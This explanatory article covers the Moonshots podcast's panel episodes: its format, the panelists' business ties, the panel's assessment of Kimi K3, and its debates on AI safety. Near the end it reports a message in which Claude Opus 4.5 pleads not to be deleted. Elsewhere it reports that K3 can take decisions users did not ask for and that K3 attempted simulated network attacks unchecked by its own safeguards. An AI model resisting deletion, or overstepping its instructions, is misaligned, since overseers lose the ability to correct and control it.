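# The panel news episodes of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis

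## What are the panel episodes, and who takes part?

Moonshots with Peter Diamandis is a technology podcast that began in October 2022 as an interview show. Its host, Peter Diamandis, is an entrepreneur with a medical degree. The most frequent format is now a panel, in which Diamandis and three or four regular colleagues spend two hours or more on the week's news, most of it about artificial intelligence (AI). He calls the regulars his "moonshot mates", or just "the mates". The segment is called "WTF Just Happened in Tech", or WTF for short, so the panel news episodes are also called WTF episodes.

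A few terms come up in nearly every episode. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the panelists dispute the definition and Salim Ismail, one of the panelists, regularly rants about it. The singularity is a period of technological change too fast to foresee, and the panel thinks it has already begun. Abundance is Diamandis's thesis that technology will make essential goods and services cheap and plentiful.

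### From interviews to a panel

The show was originally called *Moonshots & Mindsets*. Its first guests included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. For the next two years, Diamandis covered AI alongside sleep, blood sugar, spaceflight and bitcoin. Two later panelists appeared as ordinary guests within the first three months. Ismail discussed Twitter and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 (episode 11), and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, followed in December (episode 16).

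The news format grew out of conversations between Diamandis and Ismail. In February 2024 they recorded two within a fortnight. Episode 85 covered the first Neuralink brain implant and humanoid robots, and episode 87 covered Apple's headset, Google's Gemini and the price of bitcoin. By December they were putting out three joint episodes in five days.

The larger group came from the Abundance360 summit, an expensive annual gathering of executives that Diamandis runs and records for the podcast. Episode 96 (April 2024) had Mostaque on stage with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the former Google executive Mo Gawdat and the technology critic Tristan Harris. The follow-up, Moonshots' *AI Panel Discussion Pt. 2* (2024), episode 97, had nine participants, of whom Mostaque, Ismail and the investor Dave Blundin are now regulars.

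A year later, the panel was down to Diamandis, Ismail and Blundin, who made episode 170, Moonshots' *The Trillion Dollar AI Reset* (2025), on May 6. The notes describe it as "another segment" of "WTF is Happening in Tech This Week", so the format already had a name and earlier episodes. It ran for 77 minutes, which would be short for a panel episode now. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, was on the panel by that summer, when it discussed OpenAI's GPT-5. Mostaque has since become a frequent fifth member.

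### The mates

The show notes describe each panelist in one line. The notes for Moonshots episode 291, *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026), list Diamandis as the founder of XPRIZE (which runs prize competitions for technical feats), Singularity University, the weightless-flight company ZeroG and the Abundance360 summit. He chooses and ranks the stories, reads them out and decides who speaks. Health and longevity are his own subjects. He is the show's chief optimist, but he also raises many of the worries, often by asking another panelist about them.

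Ismail was the founding executive director of Singularity University and now runs OpenExO, a community and consultancy built around his idea of the "exponential organization". He is also a partner in a venture fund. He mostly discusses how technology affects companies and governments, and he consistently doubts that large ones can change.

Blundin founded Link Ventures, a venture capital firm a block from MIT, and has co-founded 24 companies, at least five of which reached valuations above $100 million. He built neural networks at MIT decades before they became popular. On the show he speaks as an investor, discussing who will make money from a development, what it resembles in business history, and where a start-up might fit.

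Wissner-Gross holds a Harvard doctorate in physics and describes himself as a physicist, computer scientist, entrepreneur and investor. He has backed or advised more than 40 technology companies, and he writes a daily newsletter, *The Innermost Loop*. He is the panelist who explains how things work. He also raises far-future possibilities, as when he answered a listener's question about energy by describing the conditions under which humanity would take Jupiter apart.

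Mostaque left Stability AI and now runs the company Intelligent Internet. The notes link to his book, *The Last Economy*, and his papers on law, personhood and governance beside his name. The other panelists also treat him as the authority on image generators and small models. When Blundin wondered in March 2026 whether progress in image generation might stall, he proposed saving the question for Mostaque the following week.

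A ten-minute stretch of the same conversation shows what the other four contribute. The AI company Anthropic had released plugins for its Claude models covering finance, banking and human resources, and software companies' share prices had dropped. Wissner-Gross said the plugins were mostly short text files of instructions and predicted that the next version of the model would make them unnecessary. Ismail described departments in which software agents do the work and people handle the exceptions. When asked whether big companies could pivot fast enough, he answered "Zero." Blundin thought the opportunity was getting bigger and recommended rereading Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Diamandis had just finished a board call in which he told the directors to give their chief executive "top cover" for drastic changes.

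They disagree there about mechanism and pace, but hardly at all about direction. Sometimes they disagree about direction too. When Burger King put an AI assistant named Patty into its employees' headsets, Diamandis called it surveillance, Ismail saw a step toward replacing the staff, and Blundin said that working with such a companion was "more empowering and engaging and fun" than working alone.

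### One episode from start to finish

Both exchanges come from episode 235 of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, *Financializing Super Intelligence, Amazon's $50B Late Fee*, which came out on March 5, 2026 and lasts 137 minutes. It is a typical WTF episode, and the order hardly varies between episodes.

The episode opens with a minute of clips from later in the conversation, ending with the catchphrase "Now that's a moonshot, ladies and gentlemen." Diamandis then welcomes the audience to what he calls the number one podcast in AI and exponential technology, promises to prepare them for the coming "supersonic tsunami," and introduces the mates. On this occasion he said that they had reached two episodes a week and were still leaving stories out, and Blundin suggested talking faster.

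The stories come in ranked order. Diamandis put Anthropic's retreat from a 2023 safety pledge first because he thought it "very significant", and it got more than sixteen minutes, longer than any other story that day. He reads a headline from a slide, adds a sentence or two of his own and asks for thoughts. On the Anthropic story everybody answered at once, so he called on Ismail, then Blundin, then Wissner-Gross, after which the panel spoke freely until he moved the discussion along.

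The remaining news falls roughly into blocks:

- AI products and deals: new Claude features, a small Chinese model that runs on a phone, Google's image generator, and Amazon's conditional investment in OpenAI.
- AI at work: a service that claims to run a thousand companies autonomously, the Burger King headset, and a clone of Uber's chief executive on which employees practice their pitches.
- Energy and chips, with new generating capacity in the United States and a $100 billion deal between Meta and AMD.
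- Biotech and longevity, then robots and air taxis.

The panel moves through stories faster as the hours pass. A Chinese health app with 100 million users, which might have filled a segment by itself, got less than two minutes.

Promotions run between the blocks. Diamandis advertises his own newsletter after the lead story and again at the end. A one-minute spot for Blitzy, a company that sells AI software for writing code, follows the Amazon discussion. After the Uber story, he spends about three minutes promoting two of his events. The summit had sold out at $50,000 a ticket, and Uber's chief executive was about to appear there. The second event, a day with Kurzweil, is open to anyone who buys 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. He introduces the health block with an advertisement for Fountain Life, a diagnostics and longevity company.

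In the last quarter of an hour, each panelist picks two questions to answer from the listeners' comments. In this episode, Wissner-Gross answered one about Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around a star), Blundin explained why nobody should envy South Korean test scores, and Diamandis wondered why websites still use CAPTCHAs. The episode ends with a music video submitted by a listener, here "Lobsters in Space", and a sign-off in which Diamandis calls anyone still listening a moonshot mate too.

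The panel episodes have a few variants. The panel records an emergency episode for a big model release, as it did for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Some episodes consist entirely of listeners' questions, such as number 289, which runs 87 minutes. The panel also planned a live show for the free stream of the March 2026 summit, and Diamandis advertised a first *Moonshots LIVE*, by application only, for September 25.

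### How much there is, and how many people listen

Moonshots released ten panel episodes between August 18 and September 17, 2026, including the question-and-answer episode. Together they last 22 hours and 48 minutes. Mostaque took part in five. Two episodes had outside guests. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who writes on US-China relations, joined episode 281, and two company founders joined episode 285. Diamandis released only a single one-to-one interview in the same month, a 50-minute conversation with the biotech entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt.

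Eight of the ten episodes came out the day after recording, while the Rothblatt interview came out more than six weeks after. Panelists in WTF episodes are therefore often reacting to announcements only days old, before outsiders have had much chance to test them.

The few audience figures available come from interested parties. Link Ventures advertises more than ten million views for what it calls Diamandis and Blundin's podcast, without giving a period or platform. Wissner-Gross's website ranks the show among the most-watched technology podcasts in the world. Diamandis calls it "number one" without citing a ranking. Ten million views is plausible for a show with this output, but it is a running total and doesn't measure how many people watch a typical episode to the end.

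### Sponsors and financial interests

All five men have their own companies or funds in the industry they discuss, which is partly why they are worth hearing. The problem is that the show discloses particular ties inconsistently.

In episode 235 Diamandis clearly disclosed his stake in Fountain Life, which sells the annual health upload he recommends. He introduced it as "one of my portfolio companies" and added that he was saying so "for full disclosure".

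He and Blundin also have a joint investment fund. The notes for episodes 281 to 286 invited applications to "Dave's and my new fund", with a link to Link Ventures. They disclose this fairly openly, but it means that they are looking to invest in the same kinds of AI businesses whose prospects they assess.

Blitzy's relationship to the show is less clear. Its chief executive, Brian Elliott, has been a guest on the podcast, and Blundin's firm, Link Ventures, is an investor. In a testimonial on Link's site, Elliott says that the company began as two founders sharing a desk in the firm's building and that Link "didn't just invest in us". He thanks Blundin for opening doors through "introductions, podcasting, and referrals". Another founder, Kush Bavaria of Ornn, also lists podcasts among the things Link did for him. So an appearance on a podcast can be part of what Blundin's firm offers the companies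 it backs, and one of those companies also sponsors the show. The Blitzy advertisement in episode 235 promises a fivefold gain in engineering speed and gives a web address, but doesn't mention any of these connections.

The written notes have become less clear about ownership. Up to episode 285, they listed the fund, Blitzy and Fountain Life under the heading "My companies", which suggested ownership, although the list also included a link to a Google guide to generative media. In episode 286, the heading changed to "This episode is brought to you by", the usual wording for a sponsor with no other connection to a show. The Google link stayed, and the panel regularly judges Google's models.

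Wissner-Gross has a tie to Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up that builds AI systems to do physics research. Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) reported that PSI came out of stealth on September 1, 2026 with $58 million, in a round led by Breakthrough Energy Ventures, the fund Bill Gates founded. The panel recorded episode 285 that day, with PSI's chief executive, Matt Pines, as a guest. The episode's title opens with "Humanity's First Star Probe", which almost certainly refers to the planned mission to Alpha Centauri. PSI is the mission's founding technical partner, according to Scientific Computing World's *Physical Superintelligence launches AI-native physics lab*.

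Wissner-Gross is PSI's founder and chief scientist. His website leads with the role but doesn't give the size of his holding, and he told readers of his newsletter, in The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence*, that he had helped found the company. However, the notes to episode 285 introduce Pines as PSI's chief executive and Wissner-Gross only as "a computer scientist and founder of Reified", his investment vehicle. Someone relying on those notes would not learn that the host and guest work at the same company.

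Every set of notes from this period ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are personal and "do not constitute Financial, Medical, or Legal advice". The panelists treat it more loosely on air. In episode 235, Diamandis said that a buyer of OpenAI shares might be up 50% within six months, once the company went public. Wissner-Gross interrupted to say that this was not investment advice. Diamandis said he was happy to give some, and Wissner-Gross asked listeners to note that the advice was from Diamandis.

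## How does the panel judge a new AI model?

The panel discussed the Chinese model Kimi K3 more fully than any other. Moonshot AI, a lab unrelated to the podcast, released it on July 16, 2026, and all five panelists met for an emergency recording within a day or two. The 127-minute recording came out on July 19 as episode 272, *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment* (2026). The panel could draw on Moonshot AI's announcement, the first leaderboards and a day of other people's demos. Moonshot AI had promised to publish the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters) by July 27. That would make K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open-weight model so far, meaning the largest that anyone can download and run.

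### The Sputnik framing

Diamandis opened by saying that America had "just experienced an AI Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. He said K3 "went straight to number one" on a leaderboard for front-end code, the code for the part of a website or app that the user sees. K3 ranked 17 places above its predecessor and passed Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

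The ranking was real and comes from Arena, a company that shows people the work of unnamed models and asks which they prefer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end work and that K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. But Moonshot's own claim was more modest than Diamandis's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) said the model "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and listed a "noticeable gap in user experience" among the limitations.

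Axios reacted much as Diamandis did, publishing *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) a day after the release. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Kimi K3* that the headline rested on Arena alone. He put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was more impressed and thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Mowshowitz also found K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, based on a preliminary, unofficial reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That makes Sputnik a poor comparison, because Sputnik was the first satellite and came as a surprise.

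Blundin called the comparison an understatement ("Sputnik times infinity") because any company or government could take the weights, adapt them to its own work and get close to the frontier without depending on an American lab. This argument is better than one based on the model ranking first, since it would also hold for a model in third place.

Diamandis said that anyone on Earth would be able to run K3 on their own premises, and he planned to put it on his Mac Studios, where he already ran an earlier Kimi. But Mostaque warned him that he would need another machine or two, because the model takes about two terabytes of memory. Moonshot AI recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, so most users of the open weights will rent access from a hosting company.

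### "There's no magic in it"

Diamandis turned first to Wissner-Gross, who had gone through the published design and found it "still essentially a transformer", the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. He picked out two modifications:

- **Mixture of experts.** Much of the network consists of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so only a small part of the model works on any one token.
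- **Linearized attention.** A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The linearized version keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, and the work grows only in proportion to the length. On the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company lists 69 layers of this kind and 24 with full attention.

His reading holds up well, except for one detail. He said Moonshot claimed that Kimi models had been the best open-weight models for nine of the past twelve months, but the company had written that they were the *largest*.

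He then asked what the American labs were spending their money on if a recognizable transformer could get this close. It's a fair question, but K3's architecture isn't enough to answer it. Moonshot's design doesn't show what Anthropic or OpenAI use internally, and labs also pay for experiments, data and the computing that serves their customers. Blundin answered that the labs had more capital than they could sensibly spend and were desperate for people with ideas.

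Mostaque agreed that the design was not very new and compared model-building to "cutting-edge manufacturing". He said everyone knows the ingredients, and the Chinese labs are getting very good at putting them together. He cited a fully equipped Chinese car that had topped the British sales chart the previous month at about a third of the price of its rivals. Moonshot AI likewise credits its combined refinements to the architecture, training and data with a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, meaning that it gets more capability from the same computing power.

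He was less reliable on the hardware. Mostaque said that Moonshot was "still on H800s", Nvidia chips a couple of generations old, and Diamandis said that the lab had "completely engineered around the compute wall" created by American export controls. The H800 claim matches what the Kimi team said about its equipment in November 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. For K3, however, The Next Web reported an arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. The American government alleged that Moonshot had also bought systems with the newer, banned Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. If that's right, Moonshot got around the export controls partly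 by buying and renting hardware, not by engineering alone.

Mostaque also said that K3 had "designed a chip for itself for its next generation", which felt to him like recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better ones. The chip in Moonshot AI's announcement was for a "nano model" built on the same architecture, and it existed only in simulation. Stronger evidence for his point, also in the announcement, is that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on its chips.

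### The cost-performance chart

Wissner-Gross asked for a scatter plot from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and called it his favorite chart. One axis is the model's score on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. The other is the model's average cost of completing one of the index's tasks. Cost per task is more useful than price per token, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them.

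A model is on the cost-performance frontier (or Pareto frontier) if no other model beats it on both score and cost. These are some of the figures from that week, as given by Artificial Analysis (2026) in its report on K3 and in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
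| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z AI | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 is on the frontier, in third place by score, as Wissner-Gross said. Opus 4.8 isn't, because K3 scores higher and costs about half as much. Within ten minutes the panel had corrected the impression left by "straight to number one", though nobody pointed out that the two claims differed.

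The chart also shows that K3's advantage was narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher for ten cents more per task. K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5, the same ratio as in Mostaque's car example. K3 is also expensive for a Chinese model. Fortune (2026) put its price at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4.

Wissner-Gross cared most about the competition. He said that the "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic had become a free-for-all, which he thought was good for companies that wanted control over their own AI. Artificial Analysis counted six labs with a model above 50 on the index, up from two in early June. Blundin objected that the chart's scale stops at 100. He said that progress will seem to level off as models approach the top, but only because the benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

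K3's position didn't last. Artificial Analysis' later comparison, *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, uses a revised index, on which OpenAI's Sol leads K3 by 47 to 44. With both models set to low effort, a task costs $0.26 on Sol and $1.15 on K3.

### Can anyone build a frontier model for 1% of the cost?

In the episode's most ambitious conclusion, Blundin said K3 had made it clear that when Elon Musk spends billions on training a giant model, "there is a 1% cost version of creating effectively the same thing." He was extrapolating from a public "speedrun", started by the researcher Keller Jordan, in which programmers compete to recreate GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as quickly and cheaply as they can. Blundin and Wissner-Gross follow the speedrun, and by Blundin's account the programmers have cut the original cost by 99%. Until K3, he said, nobody knew whether the same ideas would work on frontier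 models.

This is partly sound, because at least one idea from a very small model carried over to a very large one. The speedrun produced Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), and Moonshot trained K3 with a variant of it.

The 1% figure doesn't follow from the speedrun, which measures savings against 2019 methods that no frontier lab still uses. If Anthropic and xAI have already adopted many of the same improvements, there is far less left to save. Moonshot's announcement gives no training cost for K3, and its only efficiency figure is 2.5-fold, not a hundredfold. Even for the earlier K2, the company's chief executive told reporters that a widely quoted figure of $4.6 million wasn't official, according to Yicai Global.

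A rough calculation suggests how a figure like 1% can arise anyway. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot AI says K3 has 104 billion active parameters, about twice the 50 billion that Mostaque assumed on air. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates cost by dividing the number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves and multiplying by the rental price. If Hopper chips run at 40% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, which are also assumptions, the training cost is about $26 million.

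That is about 1% of a few billion dollars, but it's the cost of one successful training run, while the billions in Blundin's comparison are Musk's spending on a far larger model and the data center to train it. Zvi describes people making the same mistake about the Chinese lab DeepSeek in early 2025, when they compared the computing cost of one model with American labs' entire budgets. He likens this to saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food.

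Later in the episode Blundin made the claim more carefully. He said that just knowing a formula works cuts research costs by 90 or 95%, because the follower can skip the dead ends. The percentage is again a guess. The mechanism is plausible, but it requires someone else to have paid for the dead ends first.

Moonshot may have had more direct help through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. White House official Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable, though The Next Web noted that he gave no evidence. Wissner-Gross doubted that distillation explained even a substantial part of K3's performance ("It just doesn't smell right"), and Blundin agreed. Zvi thinks it clearly explains some of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it.

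### Ismail's advice to swap models

Ismail was less interested in who had won, and called frontier intelligence "a totally perishable asset" with a shelf life of weeks. He said that by the time a large company has formed a committee and compared suppliers, the model it chose is several generations old. In his view, the value therefore moves to "the architecture that can swap models", software that lets a company change models without rebuilding everything around them.

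This is probably the most useful thing anyone said about K3, and the four major launches in eight days support it. But Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if a user switches to it partway through a session with another model, because K3 relies on its own earlier reasoning. The company also says that K3 can make decisions the user didn't ask for, and it recommends writing explicit limits into the instructions. So companies can swap models between jobs, but they have to test each new one on their own work, the slow step that Ismail wanted to avoid.

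### Cooler verdicts

The panel doesn't greet every release the same way. Episode 231, from February 2026, covered Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, a test version of xAI's Grok 4.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *Top AI News*, the panelists argued about whether labs were just tuning their models to the benchmarks. The reply was that daily users had noticed large improvements that neither scores nor version numbers captured. The panel was cool toward Grok, partly because earlier versions had a reputation for doing better on tests than in real work. The panelists still recommended trying it, and agreed that the most advanced systems lacked good benchmarks.

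That suspicion would have been useful in July for K3's benchmarks, which Moonshot AI ran entirely at maximum effort. On one long coding test, Fable 5's safeguards diverted it to a fallback on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot AI acknowledges in a footnote that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Zvi treats the benchmarks as proof that K3 is a serious model, but expects them to overstate its ability modestly.

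The panel gives particular weight to mathematics. In the same February episode, according to Video Highlight, the panel describes a "wavefront" of solved problems that starts with code and mathematics and spreads to physics and chemistry. On this view, a good result in mathematics is an early sign of what will happen in other subjects. Mathematics probably appeals to the panel partly because its answers are easier to check. Chemistry needs a laboratory, so the spread may be slower than the image suggests.

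The panelists often judge a release as a business move as well as a piece of technology. They saw Anthropic as raising quality while holding its prices, much like Apple, and OpenAI as cutting prices to reach hundreds of millions of people, more like Google.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, on the day the panel recorded episode 248 of the Moonshots Podcast (2026), so they added a nine-minute segment about it at the start. Wissner-Gross called it "moderately interesting" and "a solid release". But he had already seen the scores of Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model that only selected organizations could use. He compared this to the Osborne effect, in which customers lose interest in a product because the company has announced a better one.

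Wissner-Gross and Blundin had each used Opus 4.7 for about three hours. Wissner-Gross gave it his standard test, asking for a visually stunning cyberpunk shooting game, and it passed. He also read the notes for developers and saw that Anthropic had removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, so users now had to ask for what they wanted in words. Blundin was more enthusiastic, because the model had installed itself and a terminal program it needed on his computer. He doubted its predecessor could have done that. It had also proposed much bigger budgets for his software agents, and he couldn't tell whether it cost more or was "just a better salesman".

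This sort of testing picks up things that a leaderboard doesn't show, such as a missing setting or a surprising bill. But it was done by two expert users in one afternoon, with no control and no score, and the cyberpunk game mostly tests whether Wissner-Gross likes the result.

### How much time safety tests get

The panel spent about two of its nine minutes on Opus 4.7 discussing safety. Diamandis pointed to a chart on which the new model had a lower rate of misaligned behavior (conduct its developers didn't intend). He said the change looked small to him and asked whether it was significant. He was told that "every little bit" counts for defensive co-scaling, Wissner-Gross's proposal that spending on safety should grow in proportion to AI capabilities. Nobody gave the figures or explained which behaviors Anthropic had measured. The panel then discussed a paper on using weaker models to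 supervise stronger ones.

In the Kimi episode, the subject came up when the panel showed a joke tweet in which Anthropic calls Fable too dangerous to release without guardrails and China replies, laughing, "Here's Fable but open source." Mostaque gave the most careful answer. He said the Chinese models had been trained on relatively little data about software vulnerabilities, so they were "not that great" at hacking yet, but someone could train an open model on such data within a quarter or two.

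The British and American governments' AI testing bodies backed him up within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading models, which the testers ran with their safeguards switched off. K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its own safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

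## What does the panel say about AI safety and slowing down?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when the company will hold back a model for safety reasons. The revision removed a binding commitment to halt development if safety lagged behind capability, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own*. The change was the lead story in episode 235 of Moonshots, on March 5. Diamandis said he found it concerning because many people had seen Anthropic and Google as the most responsible companies in the field.

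He described the old policy as a pledge not to train advanced AI "unless safety is guaranteed". Anthropic's 2023 text was narrower. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, listed safeguards for each level, and committed the company to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were in place. It didn't guarantee that the safeguards would work. The difference matters because Wissner-Gross's main objection was that there had never been a credible way to guarantee safety. He was probably right, but a company can keep a promise to stop under stated conditions without being able to guarantee safety.

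Blundin summarized the new standard as being "as good or better than anyone else" and called it "a very different bar." Diamandis worried that a standard tied to competitors could keep falling as they lowered theirs. By the end of the discussion, he thought the new policy was at least more honest.

### Four reactions to Anthropic's retreat

Ismail said that "safety typically fails in exponential races" and that OpenAI had opened Pandora's box. He compared the retreat to what the writer Cory Doctorow calls enshittification, in which a company promises something and gradually makes it worse. Ismail thinks that technology advances at its own pace and that human institutions have to keep up.

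Blundin blamed the lack of rules. He recalled MIT classmates who joined Google in the mid-2000s because of its motto, "Don't be evil", and then watched it buy YouTube and DoubleClick, build a browser and read people's email. He got the order wrong, because Gmail had shown advertisements based on the contents of messages since its launch in 2004, before those acquisitions. Google stopped doing this in 2017. His broader point was that competition wears down a company's principles. He thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely wanted regulation and had to choose between breaking the pledge and becoming irrelevant.

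He gave governments "maybe a few months" to set up a system for registering AI agents, chips and uses. He said that by the end of the year, people everywhere would be able to use an AI agent to make any virus or nuclear weapon they wanted. The nuclear claim is hard to take seriously, since an agent can't supply enriched uranium. He also compared the labs to American football teams that once paid players to injure the opposing quarterback, until the league decided this was bad for business.

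But AI companies, unlike the football teams, have no league. Blundin suggested that NATO, the United Nations or Congress might step in. Ismail called them "probably the three most toothless entities on the planet today." He said the panel should assume that none of them would act, but he didn't suggest another regulator.

The American government wasn't a neutral candidate either. Wissner-Gross said it was treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk and had made a deal with OpenAI. Diamandis added that the military had reportedly used Anthropic's technology to plan its attacks on Iran. Ismail thought Anthropic might win a legal challenge, and Blundin replied that this would take about three years.

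Wissner-Gross disagreed that Anthropic's pledge had been protecting anyone. He said that "any unilateral safetyism is probably a dead end", whether it comes from one heroic person or one heroic lab. He wanted safety to come from competition, with a balance and separation of powers among labs and perhaps among countries. He argued that because developers had trained early models on all of humanity's online writing, it was reasonable to expect that aligning a superintelligence (getting it to act as people intend) would take all of humanity too.

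Competition helps with some of this. A lab loses customers if its model deletes their files, and its rivals have good reason to publicize the failure. But competition does much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of an engineered virus. The constitutional comparison has a similar weakness. Courts and written law hold the branches of a government in check, and Wissner-Gross didn't say what would do that for AI labs.

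His own history of Anthropic also counts against him, because it is a story of competition turning a safety company into an ordinary one. He said the founders left OpenAI over safety, then discovered that they needed their own models, then money to train them, then revenue to raise the money, "and the cycle completes."

Diamandis wondered whether safety might emerge by itself. When Ismail said he saw no mechanism for that, Diamandis replied that nobody had seen the mechanism behind AI's other emergent properties either. It's a weak reply, because abilities that nobody planned can just as easily be dangerous.

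Diamandis also asked about Elon Musk's idea that an AI trained to seek the truth as single-mindedly as possible would be safe. Blundin called truth-seeking "just a fraction of what's needed". He said it might keep an AI from imposing one religion or outlook, but it wouldn't prevent job losses or stop companies from using what people tell their chatbots to sell them things. Nobody on the panel mentioned that an AI could know the truth and still pursue a goal its makers didn't want.

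### Stable structures

Two months earlier, the same people had a more abstract version of this argument in Moonshots' *The 2026 Timeline* (episode 221, January 9, 2026). Ismail compared technological change to ice turning into water and then steam. Money, for example, went from goats and seashells to paper and then to bitcoin. He worried that "stable structures don't form in a vapor state", and cited Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring as movements that left no institutions behind.

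Wissner-Gross took the opposite side, saying that civilization keeps adding layers that shield people from complexity, so a passenger can use a driverless car much like any other. Diamandis said this was fine as long as the technology kept working and society stayed stable enough to support it.

That explains much of the March discussion. If Ismail is right, institutions will lag furthest behind when people need them most. Blundin, who had just met Musk, argued that a few determined people choose what the rest of the world lives with, which fits his hope that somebody could still write the rules. Wissner-Gross was wary of great men in January, as he was of heroic labs in March. He can be calmer about the lack of a regulator because he expects order to develop without one.

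### "A capabilities effort in a trench coat"

In episode 221 Wissner-Gross also described safety work as "a capabilities effort in a trench coat", meaning that it ends up making models more powerful. He repeated the idea in March, saying that alignment and capabilities were inseparable. His example was Anthropic's history, which shows that a safety-minded company needs money, but not that safety research and capabilities research are the same work.

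A fair test would apply a safety technique to one of two copies of a model, then compare the copies on ordinary tasks. To show that safety work speeds up the whole field, researchers would also need evidence that labs reached new abilities sooner because of it.

The best evidence for Wissner-Gross's view is training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly as an alignment method. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method made chatbots useful enough to sell. OpenAI also found that the training lowered scores on some standard tests, an effect researchers call an alignment tax.

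*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that across dozens of models, scores on many supposed safety benchmarks rose with general ability, so a lab could report progress on safety just by building a stronger model. But more capable models did worse on one safety benchmark, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

Other safety measures hinder a model's work, as Fable 5's safeguards did when they interrupted it during Moonshot AI's coding test. Isolating a model from the internet doesn't make it better at mathematics. So "inseparable" is too strong, though Wissner-Gross has a point about methods that teach a model to do what people ask.

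His remedy is defensive co-scaling, which ties safety spending to capabilities. It's appealing because it doesn't require anyone to stop. It also fits his view that many organizations, rather than a single lab, should do the work. But he has left several things open:

- **The measure of capability.** Suppose a lab uses ten times as much computing power and its new model scores 10% higher on a combined index. Proportional spending could mean ten times the safety budget or 10% more.
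- **The starting point.** A lab that spends 1% of its budget on safety can keep to the ratio forever and still spend too little.
- **What counts as safety spending.** If alignment and capabilities really are inseparable, a lab can count almost any research toward its quota.
- **Who pays, and who checks.** Competing labs have an obvious reason to skimp, and the proposal needs an enforcer of the kind that Ismail thinks doesn't exist.

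The third problem is the most awkward because it comes from Wissner-Gross's own argument. He could avoid it by limiting the rule to defenses outside the labs, such as vaccines and software security, which an auditor can distinguish from training a bigger model.

### Opus 4.5 asks not to be deleted

The panel also discussed a message from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. It contained a plea not to be deleted and a request that readers notice the model, remember it, and be kind if they could. Ismail called this a simulation. Wissner-Gross answered the model directly ("I hear you") and cited tests of self-awareness. Ismail asked for falsifiable evidence.

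Ismail was asking for the right thing. Human writing is full of pleas for life, so a model trained on it could produce a moving one whether or not it felt anything. The plea alone therefore can't prove either that the model feels something or that it feels nothing. Calling it a "simulation" describes the output more than it explains it.

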